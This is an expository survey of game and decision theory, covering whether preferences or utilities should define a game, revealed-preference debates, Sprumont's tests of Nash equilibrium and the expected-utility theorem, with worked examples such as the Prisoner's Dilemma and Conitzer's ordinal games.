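Suppose someone's utility is 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $40 and 1 for $100. To get the 0.6, we must have learned from what she said or did that she was indifferent between $40 and a 60% chance of $100. An even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5, so we can infer that she prefers $40 for certain. Inferring one preference from another in this way is useful, and the inference could turn out wrong, but it does not tell us what caused either preference.

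Hausman also warns that if economists had nothing to say about where preferences come from, all their explanations would reduce to "she chose A because she preferred A". They could not predict, for instance, how investors' preferences for a company's shares would change when the company settled a lawsuit. Economists make such predictions all the time, by asking what people believe about the consequences and how they rank them.

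Binmore makes a similar point about a woman who would rather have an umbrella than an ice cream because rain seems likely and she wants to stay dry. He calls this preference instrumental, as he does all preferences over actions. We can keep asking for her reasons until we reach preferences he calls intrinsic, where asking why no longer helps.

The reply is that the theory of equilibrium can start from a ranking even if something else explains that ranking. The suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefers to be the only one to fink because she will go free, and the preference definition allows us to say so. Osborne and Rubinstein build this kind of explanation into the model without using utilities. The modeller lists the consequences, such as prison terms, says which consequence each action profile leads to, and assumes that a player ranks profiles as she ranks their consequences.

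Broome and Hausman would start further back, from judgements of value. On this view, a person usually prefers something because of what she thinks is good or bad about it. A standard graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green unintentionally gives the view some support by telling students to read x ≿ y as "x is at least as good as y". Hausman finds this surprising, because it sounds like a judgement of goodness when the subject is supposed to be preference.

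If Broome and Hausman are right, preferences are not the most basic thing about a player. They are still more basic than the utilities economists construct from them, which is all the argument from circularity was meant to establish. Broome's account of value also begins with a comparison, since he treats "better than" as prior to amounts of goodness.

### When the numbers come first

For some players, though, the numbers do come before the preferences. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) describes two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns $1,000. If only one does, it loses $200 while its rival earns $1,200. If both charge the low price, each earns $600. A firm prefers to undercut a high-priced rival because it earns another $200, and this explanation isn't circular because we could find the $200 in the firm's accounts without knowing its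 preferences. Hammond adds the examples of football teams, which want to outscore their opponents, and genes, which have no preferences but whose survival biologists can try to measure.

One of Osborne's exercises is a harder case for anyone who starts from rankings. It concerns fish that can mate as either male or female. One role uses up less of a fish's resources than the other, so the fish can mate more often in future. Suppose two fish that favour the same role meet, and each can either insist on it or accept either role. A fish has H offspring if it mates in its favoured role and L if it mates in the other. If both accept either role, chance assigns the roles and each has (H + L)/2 offspring on average. If both insist, they part without mating, and each can expect S offspring from looking for another partner.

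With H = 10 and L = 4, two flexible fish get 7 each. The encounter is then a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when S is between 4 and 7. If S is below 4, a fish that meets an insistent partner does better by giving way. If S is above 7, both fish do better when both insist than when both are flexible. A biologist who wants to know how the supply of partners affects behaviour can't begin with the fish's ranking, because she is trying to work out that ranking.

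But once she has worked it out, she can find the pure equilibria without the numbers. The suspects, the two firms and the fish with S = 5 all have the same ranking, so they have the same equilibrium.

Profit also determines a firm's ranking only if the firm cares about nothing else, as Osborne explicitly assumes. Even then, it may not determine how the firm ranks gambles. Suppose a firm must repay a debt of $1,100 or close. It might well prefer an even chance of $1,200 or $600 to a certain $1,000, although the gamble averages only $900. The firm still ranks certain profits from higher to lower, but the profits are no longer its cardinal utilities. Hammond also points out that when profits are uncertain, shareholders who disagree about the probabilities want the firm to do different things, so "maximise profit" may not determine what the firm should do.

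### Players without a utility function

The remaining argument for starting from preferences is that it is more general. Every payoff function gives a complete and transitive ranking, but some such rankings cannot be represented by a payoff function. A theorem proved from rankings therefore covers every player that the same theorem about payoffs would cover, and some others.

Debreu gave an example of a ranking that no payoff function can represent. A person ranks pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 by the first number and looks at the second only to break ties. Someone might rank cars this way, by fuel efficiency first and then by acceleration.

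Suppose some payoff function u represented this ranking. For every number x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because every pair with a higher first number beats every pair with a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so we could match every number between 0 and 1 with a different fraction. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

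A game with players like this can still have a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and each cares first about how high the other's number is and then about how high her own is. No utility function represents either player's ranking. But since neither can affect the other's number, each does best by naming 1, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1). Hammond similarly argues that, for individual choice, as long as a person has a ranking, it does not matter whether a utility function represents it.

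Starting from preferences adds little generality. In a finite game, every complete and transitive ranking has a payoff function, so the preference definition covers no additional players. In infinite games, the standard existence theorem assumes that preferences are continuous, which rules out ranking by one criterion and using another to break ties. Debreu proved that continuous preferences over the kinds of action sets in that theorem always have a payoff function, so writing the theorem with preference relations doesn't extend it to players without one. In the game of naming numbers, we could use each player's own number as her payoff. This would misrepresent how she feels about the other player's number but preserve every comparison that matters for equilibrium.

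The argument is stronger for players who have no complete and transitive ranking. An ordinary payoff function cannot represent their preferences, but it still makes sense to require that no player strictly prefers to switch. Theorems that do not assume continuity also cover more cases. Yu's, for example, allows payoffs from any totally ordered set, including pairs of numbers ranked by the first number, with the second breaking ties.

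If it is better to assume less, then the assumptions that preferences are complete and transitive also need a defence. Hammond complains that economists have been remarkably reluctant to ask why people should have such preferences.

### What the textbooks do

Whatever the merits of these arguments, numbers are easier to work with. Osborne, who defines games with preference relations, says so himself about most examples. Suppose that two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂ at no cost, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 is in the same position, so in equilibrium each produces 4. To describe firm 1 by its ranking, we would have to say that it weakly prefers (q₁, q₂) to (r₁, r₂) exactly when

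q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) ≥ r₁(12 − r₁ − r₂),

which is just the payoff function again. The ranking may be more basic, but with infinitely many profiles a formula is often the only practical way to write it down.

This helps to explain why textbooks differ. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein define a game using each player's preference relation and introduce payoff functions afterwards to represent it. Two of the other textbooks they list at about the same level, both from 1991, put payoff functions in the definition. *Game Theory*, by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, defines a game by its players, strategies and payoff functions, and the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities from the outset. Roger Myerson's *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* also defines a game with utility payoffs, but only after an opening chapter that derives utilities from axioms about preferences between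 lotteries.

Myerson therefore agrees with Osborne and Rubinstein that preferences come before utilities, but disagrees with them about which belongs in the definition of a game. Fudenberg and Tirole don't show how utilities are derived, but they name a kind that theorists construct from preferences.

The difference is partly about when to introduce mixed strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein also use expected payoffs once their players randomise, so an author who wants mixed strategies early saves a step by starting with cardinal payoffs. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green use both starting points in one book. They introduce consumers through preferences, which must be complete and transitive to count as rational, but they define games with von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs.

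Osborne and Rubinstein wrote in 2023 that "almost all economic theory" characterises individuals by their preferences. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, likewise write that economics generally regards preferences as more fundamental than utilities. Judging by these textbooks, economists do think of utilities this way, but their way of writing down a game doesn't reflect it. Gemp and colleagues also have a practical reason to start from rankings, since finding utilities that fit a person's preferences is delicate and slow.

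Scholars agree less about what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists and psychologists now seem to think of preferences as mental rankings, as Hicks and Allen did, rather than as patterns of choice. Philosophers still dispute whether the preferences in economic models are the mental states we talk about in everyday life or a separate theoretical concept.

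## Whether a player's preferences can be read off choices

In a Nash equilibrium, no player strictly prefers to switch strategies while the others keep theirs. This explains why the players don't switch if preferences are mental states, but if preferences are only patterns of choice, it seems to be little more than a restatement of the fact that they don't.

Dietrich and List (2012) call these views mentalism and behaviourism. They defend mentalism and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists cannot observe directly but take to be real. Behaviourists in economics can accept that people have likes and dislikes. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), they claim only that "preference" in an economic model refers to choices. An economist can describe her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, and still use "preference" at work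 to refer to choices.

### From choices to a ranking

Behaviourists can point to a theorem that grew out of Samuelson's work. It concerns someone we watch choose many times from every possible menu, noting which options she sometimes takes. She is consistent if, whenever she has taken x with y on the menu, she takes y from a menu containing x only if she sometimes takes x from that menu too. We rank x at least as high as y if she ever takes x when y is available.

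This ranking is complete, because she must take something when offered only x and y. To see that it is transitive, suppose she has taken x over y and y over z, and offer her all three. If she sometimes takes z, consistency requires that she sometimes takes y, and if she sometimes takes y, she must sometimes take x. So she sometimes takes x in any case, and x ranks at least as high as z. From any menu, she takes whatever ranks highest.

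Some economists conclude that they need nothing besides choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". Binmore applies the same idea to games.

Hausman accepts the theorem but denies that the ranking it delivers is a preference. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defines a preference as a person's comparison of two options based on everything she thinks relevant, which leads to choices only in combination with her beliefs. Suppose Bonnie would enjoy going out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. In everyday speech, she preferred to go out. Hausman thinks economists should say that she preferred to stay home, because she took her promise into account. Amartya Sen also thinks preferences underlie choices, but he separates them from commitments such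 as Bonnie's promise, so a person can knowingly choose what she does not prefer.

### A suspect who stays quiet

Suppose Ann and Bob seem to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ann stays quiet. Binmore would say it was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because he works out Ann's payoffs from what she would choose. If she would fink knowing that Bob was going to stay quiet, he gives her a higher payoff for finking alone than for both staying quiet. If she would also fink knowing that Bob was going to fink, he gives her a higher payoff for both finking than for being the only quiet one. A consistent person who would fink in both cases will also fink when she doesn't know what Bob will do. So if Ann stays quiet, we must have written down the wrong payoffs, perhaps because she cares what happens to Bob.

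A mentalist can agree that this is the most likely explanation, but there are others. Ann might have misunderstood the rules, or reasoned badly. On Sen's view, she might prefer to go free but stay quiet out of commitment, because she gave Bob her word. Hausman would count her promise as part of her preferences, so on this point he agrees with Binmore that the payoffs left something out.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees with Binmore that rational players fink in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that this is true by definition. Ann's payoffs come from choices she makes knowing what Bob will do, but in the game she doesn't know. To infer from these payoffs that she will fink in the game, we need the principle that someone who would fink whatever she learned about Bob's choice will also fink without knowing it. This principle of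 rationality is very plausible, but a person could violate it. Lehtinen adds that if choices outside the game could determine what happens in it, we would also have to consider a choice between (Quiet, Quiet) and (Fink, Fink), and both suspects would choose (Quiet, Quiet).

According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in laboratory one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and their behaviour changes markedly as they gain experience. If we read their preferences off their first choices, we must say that many of them quickly came to care less about the other player. Binmore prefers to say that beginners unconsciously follow a social norm that suits repeated dealings. This seems reasonable, but as Lehtinen points out, it is as much a psychological claim as saying that they care about each other.

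### Filling in the payoffs afterwards

If we may change the payoffs whenever someone does something unexpected, no behaviour can count against the theory of equilibrium. We could always suppose that the players are indifferent among all the profiles, which makes every profile an equilibrium. Binmore concedes the point for backward induction, which solves a game by reasoning from the last move to the first. He writes that any behaviour is compatible with it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event".

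The reply is that we have to fill in the players' preferences before we analyse the game. Binmore treats settling the payoffs as part of modelling a game, which he separates from analysing it, and he forbids changing the payoffs once the analysis has begun. If we find out from simpler decisions how Ann ranks the outcomes, we can predict what she will do in the game, and the prediction may fail. On this account, behaviourism does not make equilibrium empty, provided that people's preferences stay the same from one situation to the next.

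As Lehtinen notes, game theorists rarely find out the players' preferences first. They usually just assume some payoffs. An experimenter can also assume that the subjects are in equilibrium and infer their preferences from their choices, but then can't use the same data to test that assumption.

### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His main argument is that we cannot infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. For example, Romeo prefers eloping with Juliet to dying. He could wait for her to wake from her drugged sleep and elope with her, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead.

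Beliefs matter even more in games, because a player's choice usually depends on what she expects the others to do. In the coordination game, suppose Ann chooses B. She may like (B, B) best, or she may like (C, C) best and expect Bob to choose B. If we know she was certain Bob would choose B, we can infer that she weakly prefers (B, B) to (C, B). If we know she was certain he would choose C, we can infer that she weakly prefers (B, C) to (C, C). We can't infer either preference without knowing what she expected.

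Hausman's example is Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy most wants to be accepted, but would rather say nothing than be refused. Elizabeth most wants to refuse him, and would rather he said nothing than accept him. Darcy proposes because he expects her to accept, and she refuses. If we ignored his beliefs, we might conclude from his choice that he would rather be refused than say nothing.

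The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) defends behaviourism against this argument in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. Thoma concedes that we need to know people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. The description must fit what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, and it must include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. So Romeo did not choose death over eloping, because he did not see eloping as an option. Once the options are described this way, a preference can still be just a pattern in choices, and economists need not say anything about motives.

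The proposal fits games quite well. Ann's options become "B when Bob is going to choose B" and "C when Bob is going to choose B", and Nash equilibrium is defined by comparing exactly such pairs. But we can no longer see what someone has chosen. Hausman objects that we must first find out what she believes, which is the kind of thing Samuelson wanted to avoid. Beck argues that Thoma's proposal relies on motives as well, since a feature of an option can change Ann's choice only if she cares about it. Thoma could reply that we can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what Ann does, without asking why they matter.

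Thoma also argues against mentalism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Suppose a woman usually drinks coffee but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To give her a consistent ranking, we have to compare finely described options such as "tea before an important meeting". But on an ordinary day she has no such option in mind and just likes the taste of coffee. Beck replies that a mental preference need not be conscious and can be whatever in her leads to coffee on some days and tea on others. If we had watched her only on ordinary days, "she always prefers coffee" would fit every choice we saw but be false.

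Another common objection to behaviourism is that a pattern in someone's choices cannot explain those choices because it cannot cause them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that some explanations work by unifying instead of citing causes. Unifying here means showing that a choice belongs to a pattern that covers many others.

### Comparisons that play never reveals

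Even if we knew what all the players believed, their play would not reveal all their preferences. Ann cannot choose Bob's action, so she never gets to choose between (Quiet, Quiet) and (Fink, Fink). Hausman (2015) points out in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that the Prisoner's Dilemma includes such comparisons by definition, because each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates.

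Judgements of efficiency depend on these comparisons, but Nash equilibrium does not. If we see both suspects fink, we cannot tell whether they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma or in the altered game described earlier, in which (Fink, Fink) is best for both.

Behaviourists can appeal to hypothetical choices instead. They could ask whether Ann would choose short or longer sentences for both suspects if a prosecutor let her decide. Hausman objects that what someone would choose is no easier to observe than what she prefers. Her choice would also depend on her beliefs, for instance about whether the prosecutor will keep his word. And some outcomes can't be offered as choices. Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept him freely, which she wouldn't be doing if he chose her answer.

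### Sprumont's test

We can learn more if we see the same people play many versions of a game. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, supposes that we can restrict each player's available actions and observe which profiles the players choose under every restriction, but not their preferences. A two-by-two game has nine versions, including the full game. Four of these leave each player only one action, so the other five are informative.

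The choices are consistent with Nash equilibrium if we can find a complete and transitive ranking for each player such that the chosen profiles in every version of the game are exactly its pure equilibria. If the chosen profiles only had to be among the equilibria, any choices would be consistent, because we could say that every player was indifferent among all profiles.

Sprumont proved that such rankings exist if and only if the choices meet two conditions, which Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, states as follows:

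- Persistence under contraction. If the players choose a profile in one version, they also choose it in any smaller version that still contains it. In addition, when only one player has a choice, and a smaller version still contains something she chose, she chooses nothing there that she did not choose before.
- Persistence under expansion. If the players choose a profile in two versions, they also choose it in the version in which each player can use their actions from either.

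These are close to two of the requirements that Crescenzi places on a selector. But Crescenzi starts from the players' preferences and uses the selector to pick solutions, whereas Sprumont starts from the profiles people chose and looks for preferences that would explain them.

Suppose that Ann and Bob choose only (Quiet, Quiet) when each can stay quiet or fink, but Ann always finks when Bob can only stay quiet. This violates persistence under contraction, because (Quiet, Quiet) is still available in the smaller game, but they no longer choose it. No preferences can make the chosen outcomes the equilibria of both games. For (Quiet, Quiet) to be an equilibrium of the full game, Ann must weakly prefer it to finking alone, and then it would also be an equilibrium when Bob has no choice. So a behaviourist cannot defend the theory here by saying that we wrote down the wrong payoffs.

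Sprumont's test assumes that how players rank a profile does not depend on what else they could have done. But Ann may want to repay Bob's trust, and if the police have taken away his option to fink, he has not trusted her by staying quiet. In that case (Quiet, Quiet) is a different outcome in the two versions of the game, and the test does not apply.

We can see why the two conditions are enough by ranking each player's actions. When Bob's action is fixed, Ann is making an ordinary individual choice, so we can rank her actions as we did with menus. We do this for each of Bob's actions, and then rank Bob's actions in the same way for each of Ann's. If the players choose a profile in some version, persistence under contraction implies that each player's action is at the top of the ranking given the other's action. Conversely, if each player's action is at the top, they choose the profile whenever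 only one of them has a choice, and persistence under expansion implies that they also choose it when both do.

Fixing Bob's action also removes much of Hausman's worry about beliefs, as long as Ann knows that it is fixed. But we can't infer from her choices how she compares profiles that differ in Bob's action, and any comparisons that keep her ranking transitive fit those choices. So we can recover only the context-ordinal game, even from complete data of this kind.

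Sprumont shows that if two players choose a single profile in each version of a game, and their choices are consistent with Nash equilibrium, then those choices are also consistent with always choosing efficiently under some preferences, possibly different ones. Suppose both suspects fink whenever they can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves them both worse off than if they had both stayed quiet. But if both wanted as much finking as possible, as in the altered game, they would be choosing the best available outcome in every version.

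Choices can, however, show that two players are not in direct conflict. As we saw, if (B, B) and (C, C) are both equilibria of a zero-sum, or strictly competitive, game, then so are (B, C) and (C, B). Lee proves that to test whether players could be in a zero-sum game, we need to add only this condition to Sprumont's two. Players who choose (B, B) and (C, C) but never (B, C) or (C, B) fail the test. The test could be useful in experiments, where we know how much money the subjects can win but not what they care about. If each subject cares only about earning more than the other, a game with symmetric prizes becomes zero-sum, even if both could earn more by cooperating.

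These tests require us to observe every version of the game, and each version must have a pure equilibrium for the players to choose. The second requirement excludes Matching Pennies, even though it is a zero-sum game. Galambos gives a condition that applies when we observe only some of the versions.

Preferences are even harder to infer when players move in turn, because we see what happened but not what the players would have done if play had gone differently. Ray and Snyder (2003) devised a test for this case in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*. An observed outcome passes if some set of plans would have led to it without giving any player a reason to change their own plan, judging by what the players choose in smaller versions of the game.

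Darcy's proposal to Elizabeth fails the test, whatever strict rankings we give them. If Elizabeth could only refuse, Darcy would say nothing. In the full game he proposes and she refuses, so her plan must have been to refuse, and against that plan he would rather have said nothing. Both had clear preferences and acted on them, but Darcy was wrong about what Elizabeth would do, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.

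## Randomised play and preferences over lotteries

Changing the payoffs in the coordination game can change the mixed equilibrium without changing either player's ranking of the outcomes. Each player chooses B with probability 2/3 when the payoff at (C, C) is 2, and with probability 9/10 when it is 9.

A player whose opponent randomises has to choose between lotteries. Suppose Bob chooses B with probability ⅔ and C otherwise. If Ann chooses B, she gets (B, B) with probability ⅔ and a mismatch otherwise. If she chooses C, she gets (C, C) with probability ⅓ and a mismatch otherwise. Ann prefers (C, C) to (B, B) but is less likely to get it, so her ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine which lottery she prefers.

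Matching Pennies is an exception. Each player can only win or lose, so the lotteries differ only in the chance of winning. As long as both players prefer a higher chance of winning, the only equilibrium is for each to show Heads with probability ½, whatever payoffs we give to winning and losing.

For other games, Osborne and Rubinstein add each player's preferences over lotteries to the description of the game. We can then define equilibrium as before. A list α* of mixed strategies is an equilibrium if, for every player i,

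α* ≿ᵢ (αᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) for every mixed strategy αᵢ of player i,

where ≿ᵢ now compares lotteries over action profiles. There are still no utilities in the definition, but it asks much more of the players, who must be able to compare any two lotteries.

### The expected-utility theorem

Game theorists usually assume that these preferences satisfy four axioms, which go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two concern mixtures. A mixture of lotteries p and r is a lottery that leads to p with some probability and to r otherwise.

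- Continuity. If the player strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then she strictly prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and strictly prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.
- Independence. She weakly prefers p to q exactly when she weakly prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.

Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, gives an everyday reason to doubt each of the four. Completeness is doubtful for a shopper who stares at the pork and the chicken, unable to choose but not indifferent between them. Transitivity is doubtful when the player is a group of people who vote. Against continuity, Ianovski suggests that most people prefer £1,000,000 to £999,999, and £999,999 to a kick in the teeth, but that few would risk the kick for the extra pound, however small the risk. This example is less convincing, since people drive across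 town to save a few pounds, at some small risk of a crash.

For independence, imagine that you prefer sunbathing in the Bahamas to skiing in the Alps. A travel agent offers you a chance of whichever you choose, but otherwise you will go to Antarctica. You might now choose the Alps, so as not to arrive among the penguins with only a snorkel. But Antarctica with a snorkel and Antarctica with ski clothes are different outcomes, so you were not mixing the two holidays with the same third thing, and the axiom doesn't apply. (There are better counterexamples, in which people violate independence even though the outcomes are the same.)

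By the theorem, a player's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that she weakly prefers p to q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms, which is easy to check. Finding u is harder, and is usually done by comparing each outcome with lotteries over the best and worst outcomes.

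Suppose a player likes Paris best, then Rome, then a remote village. We first show that when the alternative is the village, she prefers a higher chance of Paris to a lower one. By independence, she prefers an 80% chance of Paris to the village for certain, because it replaces an 80% chance of the village with an 80% chance of Paris. A 40% chance of Paris is an even mixture of the 80% chance and the village. By independence again, she prefers the 80% chance to this mixture, because the mixture replaces half of the 80% chance with the village, which she likes less.

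Next, we raise the chance of Paris gradually from 0 to 1. The lottery starts out worse than Rome and ends up better, so there is a probability at which it stops being worse. At this probability it can't be strictly better than Rome, because by continuity it would still be better if we made Paris slightly less likely. For a similar reason it can't be strictly worse. So the player is indifferent between this lottery and Rome. There is only one such probability, since she strictly prefers higher chances of Paris to lower ones. Dean's *Risk and Uncertainty* proves both steps for lotteries in general.

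Suppose the probability is 0.7. We then set u(Paris) = 1, u(Rome) = 0.7 and u(village) = 0. Now take any lottery, such as a 50% chance of Paris, 30% of Rome and 20% of the village. By independence, the player doesn't mind if we replace Rome with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. This leaves a lottery between Paris and the village, in which the chance of Paris is

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71.

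That is also the expected utility of the original lottery. In the same way, she is indifferent between any lottery and a chance of Paris equal to its expected utility. Since she prefers higher chances of Paris, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

We chose 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes arbitrarily. If we choose 5 for Paris and 1 for the village instead, Rome must get 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, because she is indifferent between Rome and the 70% chance of Paris. Once we have chosen these two numbers, her preferences determine the rest, so the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

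Several other sets of axioms lead to the same result. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) lists three versions of continuity, any one of which is enough. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, requires independence only for even mixtures but needs a stronger continuity axiom. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, writes out the theorem and its proof for a computer to check, but applies continuity even when q is just as good as p. The player would then have to prefer some mixture of p and r to p, although r is worse. Independence rules this out, so only someone who was indifferent among all lotteries could satisfy Li's axioms. The version above avoids this problem because it applies only when both preferences are strict.

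### The coordination game without utilities

We can now find the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game without payoffs. For some probability p, Bob is indifferent between (B, B) for certain and a lottery that gives (C, C) with probability p and a mismatch otherwise.

Suppose Ann chooses B with probability b. If Bob chooses B, he gets (B, B) with probability b and a mismatch otherwise. By independence, we can replace (B, B) with a chance p of (C, C), so choosing B is as good for him as a chance bp of (C, C). If he chooses C, he gets (C, C) with probability 1 − b. He is indifferent when the two chances are equal:

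bp = 1 − b, which gives b = 1/(1 + p).

If p = ½, Ann chooses B with probability ⅔, and if p = 1/9, she chooses it with probability 9/10. We got the same answers from the payoffs 2 and 9, because those payoffs imply these values of p. Someone with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between (B, B) and a ½ chance of (C, C), and replacing 2 with 9 changes that chance to 1/9. Since p can be anything between 0 and 1, we can infer from the rankings alone only that b is between ½ and 1.

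Ann's probability of choosing C depends on Bob's preferences and not on her own. If Ann's answer is ½ and Bob's is 1/9, then Ann chooses C with probability 1/10 and Bob chooses it with probability ⅓. Suppose Bob's answer was also ½ before he became more willing to take risks to get to (C, C). Oddly, he still chooses C as often as before, while Ann chooses it less often, and the chance that they both choose it falls from 1/9 to 1/30.

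The same formula applies when the players disagree about where to meet. In the game that Osborne and Rubinstein call Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the payoffs are 2 for meeting at one's favourite concert, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting, each player goes to their own favourite with probability ⅔ in the mixed equilibrium. Ianovski's version has payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. The players rank the outcomes in the same order, but each would now need a ⅔ chance of meeting at their favourite, rather than ½, to give up a certain meeting at the other concert. Each goes to their own favourite with probability 1/(1 + ⅔) = ⅗.

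In these games each player distinguishes only three outcomes, so one probability is enough to describe each player's preferences over lotteries. If a player in a three-by-three game is not indifferent between any two of the nine profiles, we need seven probabilities, one to calibrate each profile except the best and the worst.

### Conitzer's two games

In the coordination game, changing the payoffs changes the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium never disappears. Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, gives two games in which the players have the same rankings but an equilibrium of one game has no counterpart in the other.

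| First game | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 7.8, 6 | 9.1, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8.1, 6 | 8.8, 6 | 7, 7 |

| Second game | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 7.9, 6 | 9.2, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8.2, 6 | 8.9, 6 | 7, 7 |

The games differ only in four of player 1's payoffs, which are 0.1 higher in the second. In one equilibrium of the first game, player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Left or Center with probability 1/2 each. Top gives player 1 an expected payoff of 8.5, while Middle and Bottom would each give 8.45. Player 2 gets 9 from Left or Center and would get 0 from Right.

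In the second game, Middle and Bottom each give 8.55 against the same mixture, so player 1 would switch. An even mixture of Middle and Bottom gives player 1 an expected 8.05 against Left, 9.05 against Center and 6.5 against Right, more than Top gives in each case. Player 1 therefore never chooses Top, so player 2 does best with Right, and then player 1 does best with Bottom. The only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), with payoffs (7, 7). It is also an equilibrium of the first game, and since it is pure, we can find it from the rankings.

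The two games differ because of player 1's attitude to risk. As long as player 2 avoids Right, Middle is riskier than Top, since its best outcome is better and its worst outcome is worse, and Bottom is less risky than Top. In the first game, player 1 is willing to choose Top if the chance that player 2 plays Left rather than Center is between ⅓ and ⅔. In the second game, Middle is better than Top if the chance of Left is below ⅔, and Bottom is better than Top if it is above ⅓, so at least one of them is always better than Top.

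Player 2 has the same payoffs in both games, so player 2 can't tell from its own payoffs which game it is. Conitzer points out that if player 1 thinks they are playing the first game and player 2 thinks it is the second, they could end up at (Top, Right), where both get 0. To guard against this, Conitzer proposes a different kind of equilibrium for cases where we know only the players' rankings.

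Attitudes to risk also affect whether two players are in direct conflict. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes x, y, z and Bob ranks them z, y, x. But both might prefer y to an even chance of x and z, and then, as Osborne and Rubinstein note, the game is no longer strictly competitive once the players can randomise. If Bob's preferences over all lotteries are the reverse of Ann's, then the negatives of Ann's utilities represent his preferences. Because expected utilities are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero, the game is zero-sum apart from those choices. Robert Aumann and others had said that this was true of every strictly competitive game with mixed strategies. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found no proof in the literature and supplied one in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

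### Changes that preserve the equilibria

We can change a game's payoffs in two ways without affecting any of its equilibria, including the mixed ones. The first is to multiply all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number. Ianovski argues that the new payoffs represent the same preferences over lotteries, and that equilibrium depends only on those preferences.

The second is to add an amount to a player's payoffs that depends only on what the others do. The player can't affect this amount, so it changes the payoffs to all of her actions equally. We did this when we subtracted 3 from a suspect's payoff whenever the other stayed quiet. Osborne's change to the Prisoner's Dilemma, from payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3, 1 and 0, does the same, adding 1 whenever the other suspect stays quiet. This changes a suspect's preferences only between lotteries that differ in how likely the other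 is to stay quiet, and she can't choose between those. Raising the payoff at (C, C) from 2 to 9 is different, because a player gets the extra 7 only if she chooses C herself.

Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, ask whether any other changes preserve Nash equilibria. They consider rules that replace each payoff with a number that depends only on that payoff. The rule can differ by player and profile, so we might square one payoff and halve another. They prove that if such rules preserve the equilibria of every game of a given size, then the rules only rescale each player's payoffs and add amounts that depend on the other players' actions.

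The proof begins with a game in which everyone gets the same payoff at every profile. Every profile is an equilibrium and must remain one after the change, so the rule for Ann's payoffs can't depend on her own action. The next game gives Ann arbitrary payoffs and everyone else 0 at every profile. Its equilibria are exactly the profiles in which Ann plays a best reply, so the rules must preserve her best replies.

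Finally, suppose Bob is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and Ann would gain by switching against one of them and lose by switching against the other. She should switch if the gain is bigger than the loss. To preserve her best replies in every such case, the rules must keep bigger differences bigger and equal differences equal. An increasing function that keeps all equal differences equal is a straight line.

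For a single game, more changes are possible. Tewolde and Conitzer reproduce an example from Liu (1996) in which Ann has three actions and Bob has two.

| Ann's payoffs | Original: Left | Original: Right | Altered: Left | Altered: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

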